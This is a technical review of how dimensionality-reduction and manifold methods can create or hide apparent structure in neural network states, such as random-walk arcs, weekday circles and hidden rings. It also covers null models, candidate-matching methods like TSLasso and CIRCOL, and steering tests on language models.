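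PCA produces the best-understood artefact. If an internal state starts at the origin and takes a step of length one in a random direction at every moment, it encodes nothing and never oscillates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PCA nevertheless turns its path into smooth waves.

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost exactly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is then the number of steps between them:

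$$\lVert x_s-x_t\rVert^2=|s-t|$$

PCA gives the same coordinates as classical multidimensional scaling of the straight-line distances, so we need the eigenvectors of the table with entries $-\tfrac12|s-t|$, after centring. For a walk of $n$ steps, try $v(t)=\cos(\pi kt/n)$, where $k$ is a whole number. Multiplying the table by $v$ gives

$$g(s)=-\tfrac12\sum_t|s-t|\,v(t)$$

As $s$ passes a time $t$, the slope of $|s-t|$ jumps from −1 to 1, so the slope of $g$ changes by $-v(t)$. The second derivative of $g$ is therefore $-v$, so $g$ is $(n/\pi k)^2\cos(\pi ks/n)$ plus a straight line. The slope of $g$ at the start is half the sum of $v$, which is zero, so the line is flat and centring removes it. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue $(n/\pi k)^2$.

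The variances fall as $1/k^2$. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, component $k$ has a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Twelve components reach 95%. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, just as the first two diffusion-map modes of a long strip do. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself once and encloses a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to these curves.

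A researcher who saw the parabola might report a two-dimensional arc with a turning point halfway through, but the plot correctly shows only the order of the states in time. Isomap would do no better, because positions two steps apart are 1.41 apart in space. A neighborhood radius of 1.2 therefore links only consecutive positions, and Isomap returns a perfectly straight line whose coordinate is elapsed time.

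An agent's memory, or a transformer's residual stream at successive tokens, may also drift gradually. Most such states don't drift without limit, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed random walks that are pulled back towards the centre. The principal components of these walks are still waves, but a stronger pull makes their variances more equal. Arcs are therefore most likely in recordings that are short compared with the network's memory. Taking one state from each of many separate sequences avoids the problem.

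An arc can still contain real information. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used PCA to follow the outputs of transformers during training, and cited the random-walk result as a reason for caution. They placed two known prediction rules in the same plot, one general and one that relies on memorized tasks. The paths of some networks curved towards the general rule before ending near the memorizing one. Distances between the outputs, measured without PCA, supported this interpretation, and a random walk would not be expected to produce the same pattern.

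### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

The random walk's path bends in the plot because distance grows more slowly than the number of steps. Positions four steps apart are only twice as far from each other as positions one step apart, so the path can't be a straight line. The same bend appears in any ordered data if the distance measure levels off as points get further apart in the order.

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls from 2005. They let $d$ be the fraction of votes on which two members disagreed. Because they trusted small values of $d$ more than large ones, they used $1-e^{-d}$ as the dissimilarity. Two members who disagree on half the votes get 0.39, and two who disagree on every vote get 0.63, less than twice as much. Multidimensional scaling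 drew a separate horseshoe for each party. Diaconis and colleagues then proved that members spaced evenly along a straight line from left to right would produce such a curve, so the bend comes from the dissimilarity even though the political ordering is real.

Neuroscientists know a related effect as phantom oscillations, a name from a 2023 paper by Shinn. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain, PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape but start at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how the shifts do it. If neuron $i$ follows a common signal $z$ with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, its response is

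$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

PCA can find a second component shaped like a signal's slope even when there is only one signal. This matters most when researchers pool neurons from different sessions. It matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can record all the entries of a network's state at the same instant.

Artifacts of smoothness are harder to avoid. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for successive proton and neutron numbers formed a helix. They considered whether the helix was an artifact of smoothness and gave two reasons to doubt that it was. The first, that a few leading components preserve most of the network's accuracy, is weak because the leading components of any smooth curve contain most of the curve. The second is stronger.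 The vectors also separate even numbers from odd ones, which smoothness can't explain because it makes neighbouring numbers similar. However, this separation doesn't establish that the helix itself is meaningful.

### Clusters, sampling and averages

t-SNE and UMAP can break a continuous shape into clusters. Scatter 1,000 points at random along a line and link each to its five nearest neighbours. Chance gaps will break the graph in about nine places on average, leaving roughly ten pieces. UMAP then has nothing to pull the pieces together and may draw ten clusters. With 15 neighbours, the graph almost never breaks.

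The choice of inputs can determine which variable PCA identifies as the main one, even when the network stays the same. Suppose a network stores near-certain beliefs about three hidden states at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the inputs lead to each corner equally often, the two components have equal variance. If 90% lead to the first corner and 5% to each of the others, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance and separates the first state from the other two.

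If prompts differ in only one quantity, such as the temperature mentioned in a sentence, and the network responds smoothly, its internal states must form a curve. Their intrinsic dimension of one then comes from the choice of prompts. Whether the curve is straight or its ends meet may still be informative about the network.

Averaging by label discards the variation among states that share a label. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) averaged the states of three language models by how deeply a token was nested in brackets, from 0 to 10. In the middle and later layers, one principal component held more than 90% of the variance of the averages, which they interpret as a one-dimensional manifold. They caution that this describes the averages and that individual tokens may not lie near the same line. Even for the averages, a dominant component does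 not establish a scale for depth. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. If ten averages coincided and the eleventh stood apart, one component would hold all the variance.

### When PCA hides a ring

PCA can also miss a shape, as it did with the ring that Jerpelea planted in text. A ring of radius one has a variance of 0.5 in each of two directions. If the states also contain two unrelated variables with a variance of 2 each, the first two components hold 80% of the variance and show only those variables.

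Even when PCA keeps the right plane, its variances give little information about the shape of the data within it. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three data sets that have the same principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

*Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) reports a hidden ring in nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. Two principal components explain 94% of the variance, and their plot shows a loose cluster. t-SNE drew a ring with cosine distance but not with ordinary distance. Cosine distance compares the directions of two points from the average tooth and ignores how far they are from it. Persistent homology found one dominant loop with cosine distance and several moderate ones with ordinary distance.

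The ring may well be an artefact of cosine distance. This distance depends only on the points' directions from their average, so it turns a filled, flat disc around that average into a ring. The teeth lie close to a plane, so a filled oval cloud could give the same t-SNE picture and the same loop. Such a cloud could also explain why the cosine distances pile up near their smallest and largest values, which Marchetti gives as further evidence.

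### The weekday circle

The days of the week form a circle, in calendar order, in the internal states of several language models. Many researchers treat this circle as the standard example of a curved representation. It is a hard case because the circle is real and reproducible, yet it can be predicted from a simple property of text.

Suppose the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the weekly cycle, with values $c_0$ for a day and itself and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for days one, two and three apart. Each row of the similarity table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are cosine and sine waves around the cycle, in pairs with the same eigenvalue:

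$$\lambda_k=c_0+2\sum_{d=1}^{3}c_d\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kd}{7}\right)$$

If days of the week that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 days apart, counting around the week, have similarities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the similarity matrix has eigenvalues 1.29, 0.48 and 0.36 at frequencies $k$ = 1, 2 and 3. Each of these eigenvalues has a pair of eigenvectors. After centring, the $k$ = 1 pair holds 61% of the variance and gives day $j$ the coordinates $\cos(2\pi j/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/7)$, up to scale, so the first two principal components place the days at seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The points are in calendar order because similarity falls with distance. A different pattern of similarities could put the days on a circle in another order.

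*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the similarities to text. How often two months appear near each other in Wikipedia depends mostly on the interval between them. Simple word embeddings, which learn only from such counts, also arrange the months in a circle, and the predicted shape agrees well with the internal states of a large language model. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months appearing together, because the months' counts with other words also reflect the time of year. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August".

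The argument also applies to shapes other than circles. Karkada and colleagues found that the counts for pairs of historical years fall roughly exponentially with the gap between the years, as Diaconis and colleagues assumed for similarities between legislators. They found that this decay predicts an open, rippled curve. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) similarly derives waves for physical systems that look the same from every site.

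The days of the week also form a circle in an embedding that can do no calendar arithmetic, so the circle can't show that a language model has a special mechanism for cyclic time. Later layers may still use the circle, and Karkada and colleagues argue that these shapes matter because models exploit them in computation. The circle is good evidence that the model's similarities between days follow the weekly cycle, but it is an artefact if taken as evidence that the model calculates with it.

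There is less evidence that position around the circle is a continuous coordinate. Researchers usually average the states for each day and draw a smooth curve through the seven averages, so everything between the averages comes from the fit. *Spokes, not a Ring* looked for states in the gaps in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the states mostly stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre. Averaging those states would have created a point between the days, where few of them lay.

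In ordinary web text, states for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Swapping the other six days into each excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the spread to 0.23 and left seven clusters. Most of the scatter had come from context shifting all seven days together. On this evidence, the coordinate is a label with seven values in a meaningful order. The study doesn't call the circle spurious, and it notes that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

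### Null models

A null model is data that shares the ordinary statistics of the real data but lacks the claimed structure. The researcher runs the whole analysis on many such data sets and counts how often the result is at least as striking as the real one. If this happens $m$ times in $K$ runs, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+K}$$

A low p-value rules out only what the null model contains.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it can rule out |
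|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned to the wrong states | The cloud and the set of labels | A readout flexible enough to fit anything |
| Each entry's record shifted in time by a different amount | Each entry's own history | Patterns from entries that change slowly but independently |
| Each entry's record with randomized phases | How strongly each entry varies at each frequency | Loops from unrelated slow fluctuations |
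| Gaussian noise with the same covariance | PCA's directions and variances | Shapes that ordinary correlation explains |
| A random walk | Gradual change | Arcs from accumulated random steps |
| An untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Structure that comes straight from the inputs |

Suppose we record 100 successive states of an agent with 64 memory units. The first two components hold 78% of the variance, and the states trace a smooth arc in them. To test this share, we make 999 copies of the data, shuffling each unit's values in time independently of the other units. In independent noise of this size, two components hold about 9% of the variance. None of the shuffled copies comes near 78%, so $p$ = 1/1,000. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* uses a permutation test with 10,000 iterations to judge a component's share of the variance.

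Now we compare the same recording with 999 random walks in 64 dimensions. The walks' first two components explain an average of about 76% of the variance (standard deviation about three percentage points). Roughly 300 of the walks reach the recording's 78%, so $p$ is about 0.3. The first test showed that the units don't vary independently from moment to moment, but this one gives no reason to think that the arc represents anything beyond gradual change.

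Noise with matched covariance can be used to test for a hole in the data, but not to test the variance shares, because its expected shares are the same as the real data's. A ring of radius one has no points within half a radius of its centre, while Gaussian noise with the same covariance has about 22% of its points there. With 100 points, noise would almost never leave that region empty, but with seven points, such as seven day averages, it does so 17% of the time. An empty centre is therefore poor evidence for a weekday circle. Calendar order is better evidence, because it is only one of 360 possible orders for seven points on a circle, ignoring starting point and direction. But text statistics also predict calendar order, so finding it rules out luck but not text statistics as the explanation.

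A loop traced over time needs a null model that preserves slow change. Terzić (2026), in *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns*, does this for astronomical measurements. The test adds up the signed area that successive points sweep out,

$$A=\tfrac12\sum_i\left(x_iy_{i+1}-x_{i+1}y_i\right)$$

and divides it by the area of the smallest convex outline around the points. Terzić compares the result with shuffled time orders, with pairs of unrelated series in which each value depends partly on the one before, and with phase-randomized copies. Two unrelated series that both vary slowly can easily trace a loop. During a flare of the galaxy Markarian 421, brightness and spectrum traced a visible loop with a normalized area of 0.64. The loop held up against measurement error, but it did not reach significance against the null models.

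Untrained networks are a useful comparison for any claim about learning, because even random weights can pass on information about recent symbols. This is presumably why Ray and colleagues' network had an R² of 0.45 before training, compared with 0.985 after.

### Repeating the analysis

Resampling the inputs shows whether a pattern depends on a few unusual states. Researchers should resample whole sequences, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as separate evidence. Changing the settings can reveal clusters that the method created, like those in the 1,000-point example, which disappear when the number of neighbours rises from 5 to 15.

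A second method is a useful check only if it doesn't share the step that might be causing the pattern. Marchetti used persistent homology to confirm the t-SNE ring, but both methods used cosine distance, so their agreement does little to rule out cosine distance as the cause of the ring.

Retraining the network from a different random start tests whether the structure is an accident of one run. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful run gives the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the true variables behind the data. Agreement between runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability.

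The comparison has to allow for the right transformation. For the final layer of a next-token predictor, theory allows any invertible linear map. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that two ideal runs differ by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

if the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of no more than $1+L$. This factor is 0.14 when $L$ is 1% and 0.46 when it is 10%, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

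Agreement between two networks can also be meaningless if any linear map is allowed when aligning them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can carry almost any seven points exactly onto any other seven, so the two networks' average states for the seven days of the week will almost always match. A fair test fits the map on some inputs and measures the match on others.

Two sets of coordinates can match in a fair comparison because they share an artefact. Two language models trained on similar text will both have a weekday circle if text statistics produce it. The first PCA coordinates of two independent random walks would also agree almost perfectly, because both are proportional to $\cos(\pi t/n)$ at time $t$.

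## What a coordinate stands for

A coordinate that recurs across retrained networks is stable, but it may not correspond to anything a person could name. In Levinson's search of Gemma, for example, one group's coordinates predicted the next token well but had no clear meaning. Conversely, a researcher can easily find a plausible name for one axis of a UMAP plot, although the axis may point in a different direction in the next run.

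### Why a smooth colouring is weak evidence

Researchers usually name a coordinate by colouring each point of the embedding by some variable and checking whether the colour changes smoothly. Koelle, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Manifold Coordinates with Physical Meaning*, call such manual inspection pervasive in many scientific fields. However, any variable closely correlated with the right one also gives a smooth picture.

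Suppose an agent walks down a long corridor, and one coordinate of its internal state tracks the time since it set off, plus noise with a standard deviation a fifth that of time. The agent rarely stops, so time and distance from the entrance have a correlation of 0.95. The coordinate has a correlation of 0.98 with time and 0.93 with distance. If the states are plotted along this coordinate, the colours change smoothly whether they represent time or distance, and a researcher who tried only distance would conclude that the agent tracks its location.

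Holding one variable fixed separates elapsed time from distance. If the variables are normally distributed, the coordinate has no correlation with distance among moments with the same elapsed time, but still has a correlation of 0.84 with time among moments at the same distance. This comparison works only because the agent sometimes stops. Otherwise, we could not tell from the recordings whether the coordinate stands for time or distance.

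The toluene molecule comes close to that extreme. Chemists describe rotation around a bond by a torsion, the angle between two planes defined by a chain of four atoms. The bond between toluene's methyl group and its benzene ring has six torsions, because any of three hydrogen atoms can start the chain and either of two carbon atoms can end it. All six change together as the bond turns, so each colours the ring of toluene configurations about equally well.

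### Matching gradients

Meila and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a regression called ManifoldLasso. The researcher supplies a list of candidate functions, such as all the torsions in a molecule, and the algorithm picks the few that account for the embedding.

Suppose an embedding coordinate $\phi$ is an unknown smooth function $h$ of a few candidates $g_1,\dots,g_s$. The function may be far from linear, but the chain rule gives a linear relation between gradients, the vectors that point in the direction of fastest increase:

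$$\nabla\phi=\frac{\partial h}{\partial g_1}\nabla g_1+\dots+\frac{\partial h}{\partial g_s}\nabla g_s$$

If $\phi=g_1g_2$, for example, then $\nabla\phi=g_2\nabla g_1+g_1\nabla g_2$. The weights differ from point to point, but the same two candidates appear everywhere.

The algorithm first runs PCA on the neighbourhood of each point to find the directions that lie along the manifold, and projects the candidates' gradients onto them. It then estimates the gradients of the embedding coordinates from nearby points, correcting for the way the embedding stretches distances. Finally, it chooses weights $\beta$ to minimize

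$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert y_{ik}-X_i\beta_{ik}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{mn}}\sum_{j}\lVert\beta_j\rVert$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is the gradient of the $k$-th embedding coordinate at point $i$, the columns of $X_i$ are the candidates' gradients there, and $\beta_j$ contains candidate $j$'s weights for all $n$ points and $m$ coordinates. The second term, a group lasso penalty, removes whole candidates from the model instead of single weights. The researcher raises $\lambda$ until the number of remaining candidates equals the intrinsic dimension, which must be known beforehand.

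Multiplying a candidate by ten would cut its weights to a tenth and make the algorithm more likely to select it, so the algorithm first divides each candidate by its typical gradient length. That length includes change in directions that leave the manifold, so the rescaling also favours candidates that vary mostly along the manifold.

In one of its first tests, ManifoldLasso found the two correct torsions for ethanol, but from a list of only four. In another, a synthetic test on a product of two candidates with added noise, it missed one candidate because that candidate's weights shrank too fast as $\lambda$ rose.

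Zhang, Koelle and Meilă (2023), in *Dictionary-based Manifold Learning*, dropped the embedding altogether. Their method, TSLasso, looks for candidates whose gradients can together produce every direction along the manifold. If the manifold has dimension $d$, the objective is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert I_d-X_iB_i\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{dn}}\sum_j\lVert B_{\cdot j}\rVert$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix, whose columns are the $d$ directions, $B_i$ holds the weights at point $i$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squared entries of a matrix. Without an embedding to compute, the regression needs only a small sample of points. Zhang and colleagues used 100 of 50,000 simulated configurations in each run:

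| Molecule | Intrinsic dimension | Candidate torsions | Selection in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 1 | 30 | One of the six methyl torsions every time |
| Ethanol | 2 | 12 | The same two torsions every time, one for each of two bonds |
| Malonaldehyde | 2 | 12 | One torsion for each of two bonds in 24 runs |

These results identify the bonds that rotate but not a single torsion as the true coordinate, even for ethanol, because the torsions around each bond have nearly parallel gradients. A small difference in scaling could make the algorithm choose the same torsion every time. A researcher should therefore report all the interchangeable candidates along with the chosen one.

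Zhang and colleagues prove that TSLasso finds the right candidates with enough data, but only under strict conditions. The theorem requires that only one set of candidates can parametrize the manifold, which seems to conflict with having six interchangeable torsions. It also limits the overlap between the gradients of right and wrong candidates. For two gradients that lie along the manifold, overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, and on a two-dimensional manifold it must stay below 0.5. But if the two right gradients are perpendicular and lie along the manifold, any third direction along it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives an overlap of at least 0.71. In that case the guarantee covers only wrong candidates that vary largely off the manifold, which excludes close rivals like distance and time.

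Gradients are harder to obtain for a neural network than for a molecule. A formula gives a torsion from the positions of the atoms, so its gradient can be calculated exactly. The time since an agent set off has no such formula in terms of the agent's internal state, so a researcher who knows its value only at the recorded states would have to estimate its gradient from neighbouring ones. Meila and colleagues mention this option, but their tests on real data all used molecules.

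### Matching loops to angles

ManifoldLasso and TSLasso treat a torsion as an ordinary number, which jumps when the angle completes a turn. CIRCOL, the 2026 method from Grande and Meilă, works with angles directly. It has five steps:

1. Find the long-lasting loops in the data with persistent cohomology, and spread each loop's full turn smoothly over the links between neighbouring points.
2. For each candidate angle, record the change along every link as a fraction of a turn, going the shorter way round.
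3. Compare these changes with those of each loop to find how many turns the candidate makes around it.
4. Add up the squared changes, weighted to correct for uneven sampling, to get the candidate's cost.
5. Go through the candidates from cheapest to most expensive. Keep each one whose list of turns is not a combination of the lists already kept, and stop when there are as many candidates as loops.

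In the earlier example of six points spaced evenly around a circle, the true angle changes by 1/6 of a turn on each link and makes one full turn. With equal weights, its sum of squared changes is 6 × (1/6)², or 0.17. A candidate equal to twice the true angle changes by 1/3 of a turn on each link, makes two turns and has a sum of 0.67. A candidate that rises by 0.1 of a turn on three links and falls by 0.1 on the other three has a sum of only 0.06, but CIRCOL rejects it because it makes no turns, and selects the true angle.

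On ethanol, CIRCOL found two loops and matched each to one torsion. Some other torsions wound around both loops at once. They would also have been valid choices, but CIRCOL penalized them more.

Grande and Meilă then used recordings of head-direction cells from the postsubiculum, another part of the mouse brain. The tracked head direction, when included in the list of candidates, made close to one turn around the loop. For a harder test, they removed it and chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle. They built one candidate angle for each of the 360 possible circular orders of these cells, and CIRCOL selected the correct order.

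A random guess would succeed once in 360 tries, so this is strong evidence that the loop follows the order of the cells' preferred directions. It is weaker evidence about which behavioural variable the loop represents. A running mouse usually moves in the direction its head points, so its direction of movement would probably also go once around the same loop. CIRCOL would select the smoother of the two measurements, which need not be the one the cells encode.

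A loop counts as unexplained if no candidate variable turns around it. Grande and Meilă prove that, in the ideal continuous case, a loop that isn't present in the underlying manifold will be unexplained. But a real loop will also be unexplained if its variable is missing from the list, so an unexplained loop needs the checks for artefacts before anyone discards it. CIRCOL also requires a clear loop, and many variables don't form one.

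### Comparing states with a computed belief

If a task is simple enough, researchers can calculate the belief an ideal observer would hold and compare it with the network's states. This belief is a more specific candidate for what a coordinate stands for than a named variable is, because researchers can derive its value from theory for every possible history.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning. Such an agent practises on many versions of a task until it can adapt to a new version from its recent experience, which it stores in a recurrent layer. The conventional agents learned everything from reward. In the other agents, the recurrent layer learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network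 learned to act on the resulting representation. Both kinds of agent passed their memory through a narrow layer, or bottleneck, of the same size.

In one of the tasks, called Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening that door loses the agent 100 points, and opening the other earns 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses one point, and in the easier version it hears the correct side 80% of the time. The ideal belief is the probability that the tiger is on the left. If the tiger stays put, hearing "left" once raises this from 0.5 to 0.8, and then hearing "right" returns it to 0.5. The opposite order also leads to 0.5, so an agent that stores the two histories as different states keeps information beyond the belief.

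Ordinary decoding misses this difference, because a decoder can map both states to 0.5. Kuo and colleagues therefore trained one network to predict the ideal belief from the agent's state and another to predict the agent's state from the belief. The second network fails if the agent's state contains details that the belief omits. They also measured how much expected reward changed when they replaced the states with the translated ones.

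The two directions gave different results in a version of Tiger where the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step. The mean squared error in predicting the belief from the bottleneck was tiny for both agents, 0.0004 for the conventional agent and 0.0010 for the predictive one. The error in predicting the bottleneck from the belief was 0.063 for the conventional agent and 0.018 for the predictive one. Decoding alone would have shown no advantage for the predictive agent, although its bottleneck matched a belief more closely.

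The belief could be decoded accurately even from the recurrent layers of untrained networks, so accurate decoding alone doesn't show that a network has learned the belief. A random recurrent network tends to put each history in a different place, and a flexible decoder can work out the belief from there. Training didn't make the recurrent layers compact. On a simple gambling task, the error in predicting the predictive agent's state from the belief was 0.21 for the recurrent layer and 0.008 for the bottleneck.

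Differences in scale complicate these comparisons. Shrinking a layer's activity tenfold cuts a squared error in predicting it by a factor of 100 without changing what the layer represents, so the states should first be put on a common scale. The reward comparison is less exposed to this problem. On that comparison, the agents differed little in several tasks, but the predictive ones did better in others. In a task where the agent steers a cart to a hidden goal, translating the bottleneck's states into beliefs gave a reward difference of 0.34 for the conventional agent and 0.16 for the predictive one. In another task, a game with eleven options, one option gives little reward but reveals which of the other ten gives the most. Only the predictive agents learned the best strategy, and their bottlenecks were much closer to the ideal belief in both directions.

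The same two-way test would suit coordinates from an unsupervised embedding. If the coordinates predict the belief but the belief doesn't predict them, the coordinates also contain other information.

### A belief planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea planted a hidden variable with known rules in natural-looking text, which made a comparison with the ideal belief possible. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 passages of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the model's internal state along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the text alone.

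An ideal observer knows the ring's transition probabilities $T_{ij}$ and the probability $P_j$ that Gemma gives to each token under direction $j$. Its belief follows the same kind of rule as in Mess3:

$$b_t(j)\propto P_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

where $x_t$ is the latest token and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Jerpelea fitted a linear readout of this belief on 4,000 new passages and tested it on another 1,000. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest predicted probability was the true one for 57.7% of tokens. The ideal observer managed 76.2%, and random guessing would give 12.5%.

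Two control models help explain these scores. The first was trained on text that Gemma wrote without pushing. Its states gave a low R² but still identified the active direction more often than chance, presumably because the eight directions also occur in normal writing.

The second control learned from text with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying in the same direction, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. On the ring text, its R² was 0.41 and its accuracy 52%, so most of the readout's success doesn't depend on having learned the ring. This control may well represent beliefs about the direction too, since after enough tokens from one direction, that direction is nearly certain under both sets of rules. The main model's R² was 0.08 higher, which is the evidence that it had learned which switches are possible. Jerpelea checked this by comparing the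 two models only on tokens before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help, and they performed equally well.

The experiment also showed why a ring in a PCA plot may not mean that the network stores directions as a ring. When Jerpelea averaged the main model's states over all tokens for each direction, the first two principal components placed the eight averages on a ring in the right order. But just after a switch, a state may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. Suppose the network stored no ring, only eight perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for each direction, and each average contained 80% of its own vector and 10% of each neighbour's. PCA would still place the averages on a perfect ring, which would hold 41% of the variance.

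This is why the earlier test, in which the true order beat all others, used only tokens from before the first switch. The ring accounts for 38% of the variance, only modestly more than the 29% that any order would give for eight equally separated points. But in both control models, the true order ranked near the middle.

### What the list leaves out

All these methods can only return concepts that someone already had, because a researcher has to supply the candidates. ManifoldLasso and TSLasso make this weakness worse by returning as many candidates as the manifold has dimensions, even if none of them is right. If a network used a variable that no human had thought of, these two methods would return the candidates most closely related to it.

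One reply is that we can measure what the candidates fail to explain. With TSLasso, we can refit the selected candidates without the penalty and compute the squared error $\lVert I_d-X_iB_i\rVert_F^2$. This error is zero wherever the candidates' gradients span every direction along the manifold, and rises by one for each direction they miss. But almost any two unrelated candidates that vary along a surface will span both of its directions, so the error can reveal a missing coordinate but not a wrongly named one.

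A stricter test is to predict the coordinate itself from all the candidates together, on held-out states, and compare the result with the coordinate's stability across retrained networks. Suppose two retrained networks give coordinates that correlate at 0.95 on the same inputs. If their errors are independent and equally large, 95% of the variance in each coordinate is reproducible. If the candidates predict 70% of the variance, about 25% is reproducible but unexplained. That 25% could still be an artefact that both networks share, or a combination of the candidates that the prediction model was too simple to find.

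Measured head direction does not fully account for the ring in the mouse thalamus recordings, because position on the ring explained more of the covariance between cells. To test whether the ring stands for the direction the animal believes it is facing, researchers would need recordings from moments when the animal is probably mistaken, such as just after someone has moved a landmark.

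## Whether the network uses the coordinate

A coordinate can closely match a known variable without affecting what the network does. Suppose a layer's state is $(u,v)$ and the next layer depends only on $u$. A probe can decode $v$ perfectly, and an embedding may display it as an axis, but changing $v$ has no effect on later layers. Networks can carry information that they haven't learned to use. Kuo and colleagues decoded the ideal belief accurately even from untrained recurrent layers.

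In the Mess3 transformer, Emneby, Yocum and Allen read the beliefs from two different planes. To find out which plane the network uses, a researcher has to intervene on the states rather than just record them. In an intervention called steering, the researcher runs the network on an input, stops at one layer, moves the state along the coordinate while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, and lets the run continue. Almost any large disturbance changes the output, so the researcher has to predict the specific change beforehand.

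In Mess3, after an A and then a B, the ideal belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), and the correct probabilities for the next symbol are 0.348 for A, 0.504 for B and 0.148 for C. If we move the network's internal state to the point for (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), its probabilities for A and B should swap, to 0.504 and 0.348, while C stays at 0.148. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce both results.

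Even this result would reveal little about belief updating if the intervention came after the last layer. Later positions in a transformer don't use that layer's states, so changing them affects only the next forecast. To test whether the network builds later beliefs on the current one, a researcher would have to intervene at an earlier layer and check the forecasts for several symbols. The transformer might still compute its later beliefs from the original symbols instead of the altered state.

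*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) turns this kind of test into a benchmark. Experimenters choose the hidden Markov process, so they know what effect a change of state should have. They also compare the trained transformer with an untrained one.

### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues intervened on Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, a few layers before the output, and reduced it to 64 principal components. They averaged the states for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a closed loop for weekdays and months but not for letters and ages. They fitted a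 second curve to the model's average output probabilities, using Hellinger distance.

Before intervening, they compared the curve of internal states with the output curve. If the shapes match, distances along one should be proportional to distances along the other. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the correlation between these two distances. The second gives the correlation when straight-line distance between the same internal states replaces distance along their curve. The other columns give the results of the interventions.

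| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation from natural outputs, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Reverse search, R² | Straight line, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

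The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters and ages when they fitted the curves. Distance along an open curve is the sum of the steps in between. If the states for the 91 ages had been unrelated vectors of similar length, a curve drawn through them in numerical order would still have had roughly equal steps, so distances along it would have matched distances along any other evenly spaced curve almost perfectly. For weekdays and months, the researchers computed position around the loop from the first two principal components, without using the calendar order, so those correlations depend less on their choices.

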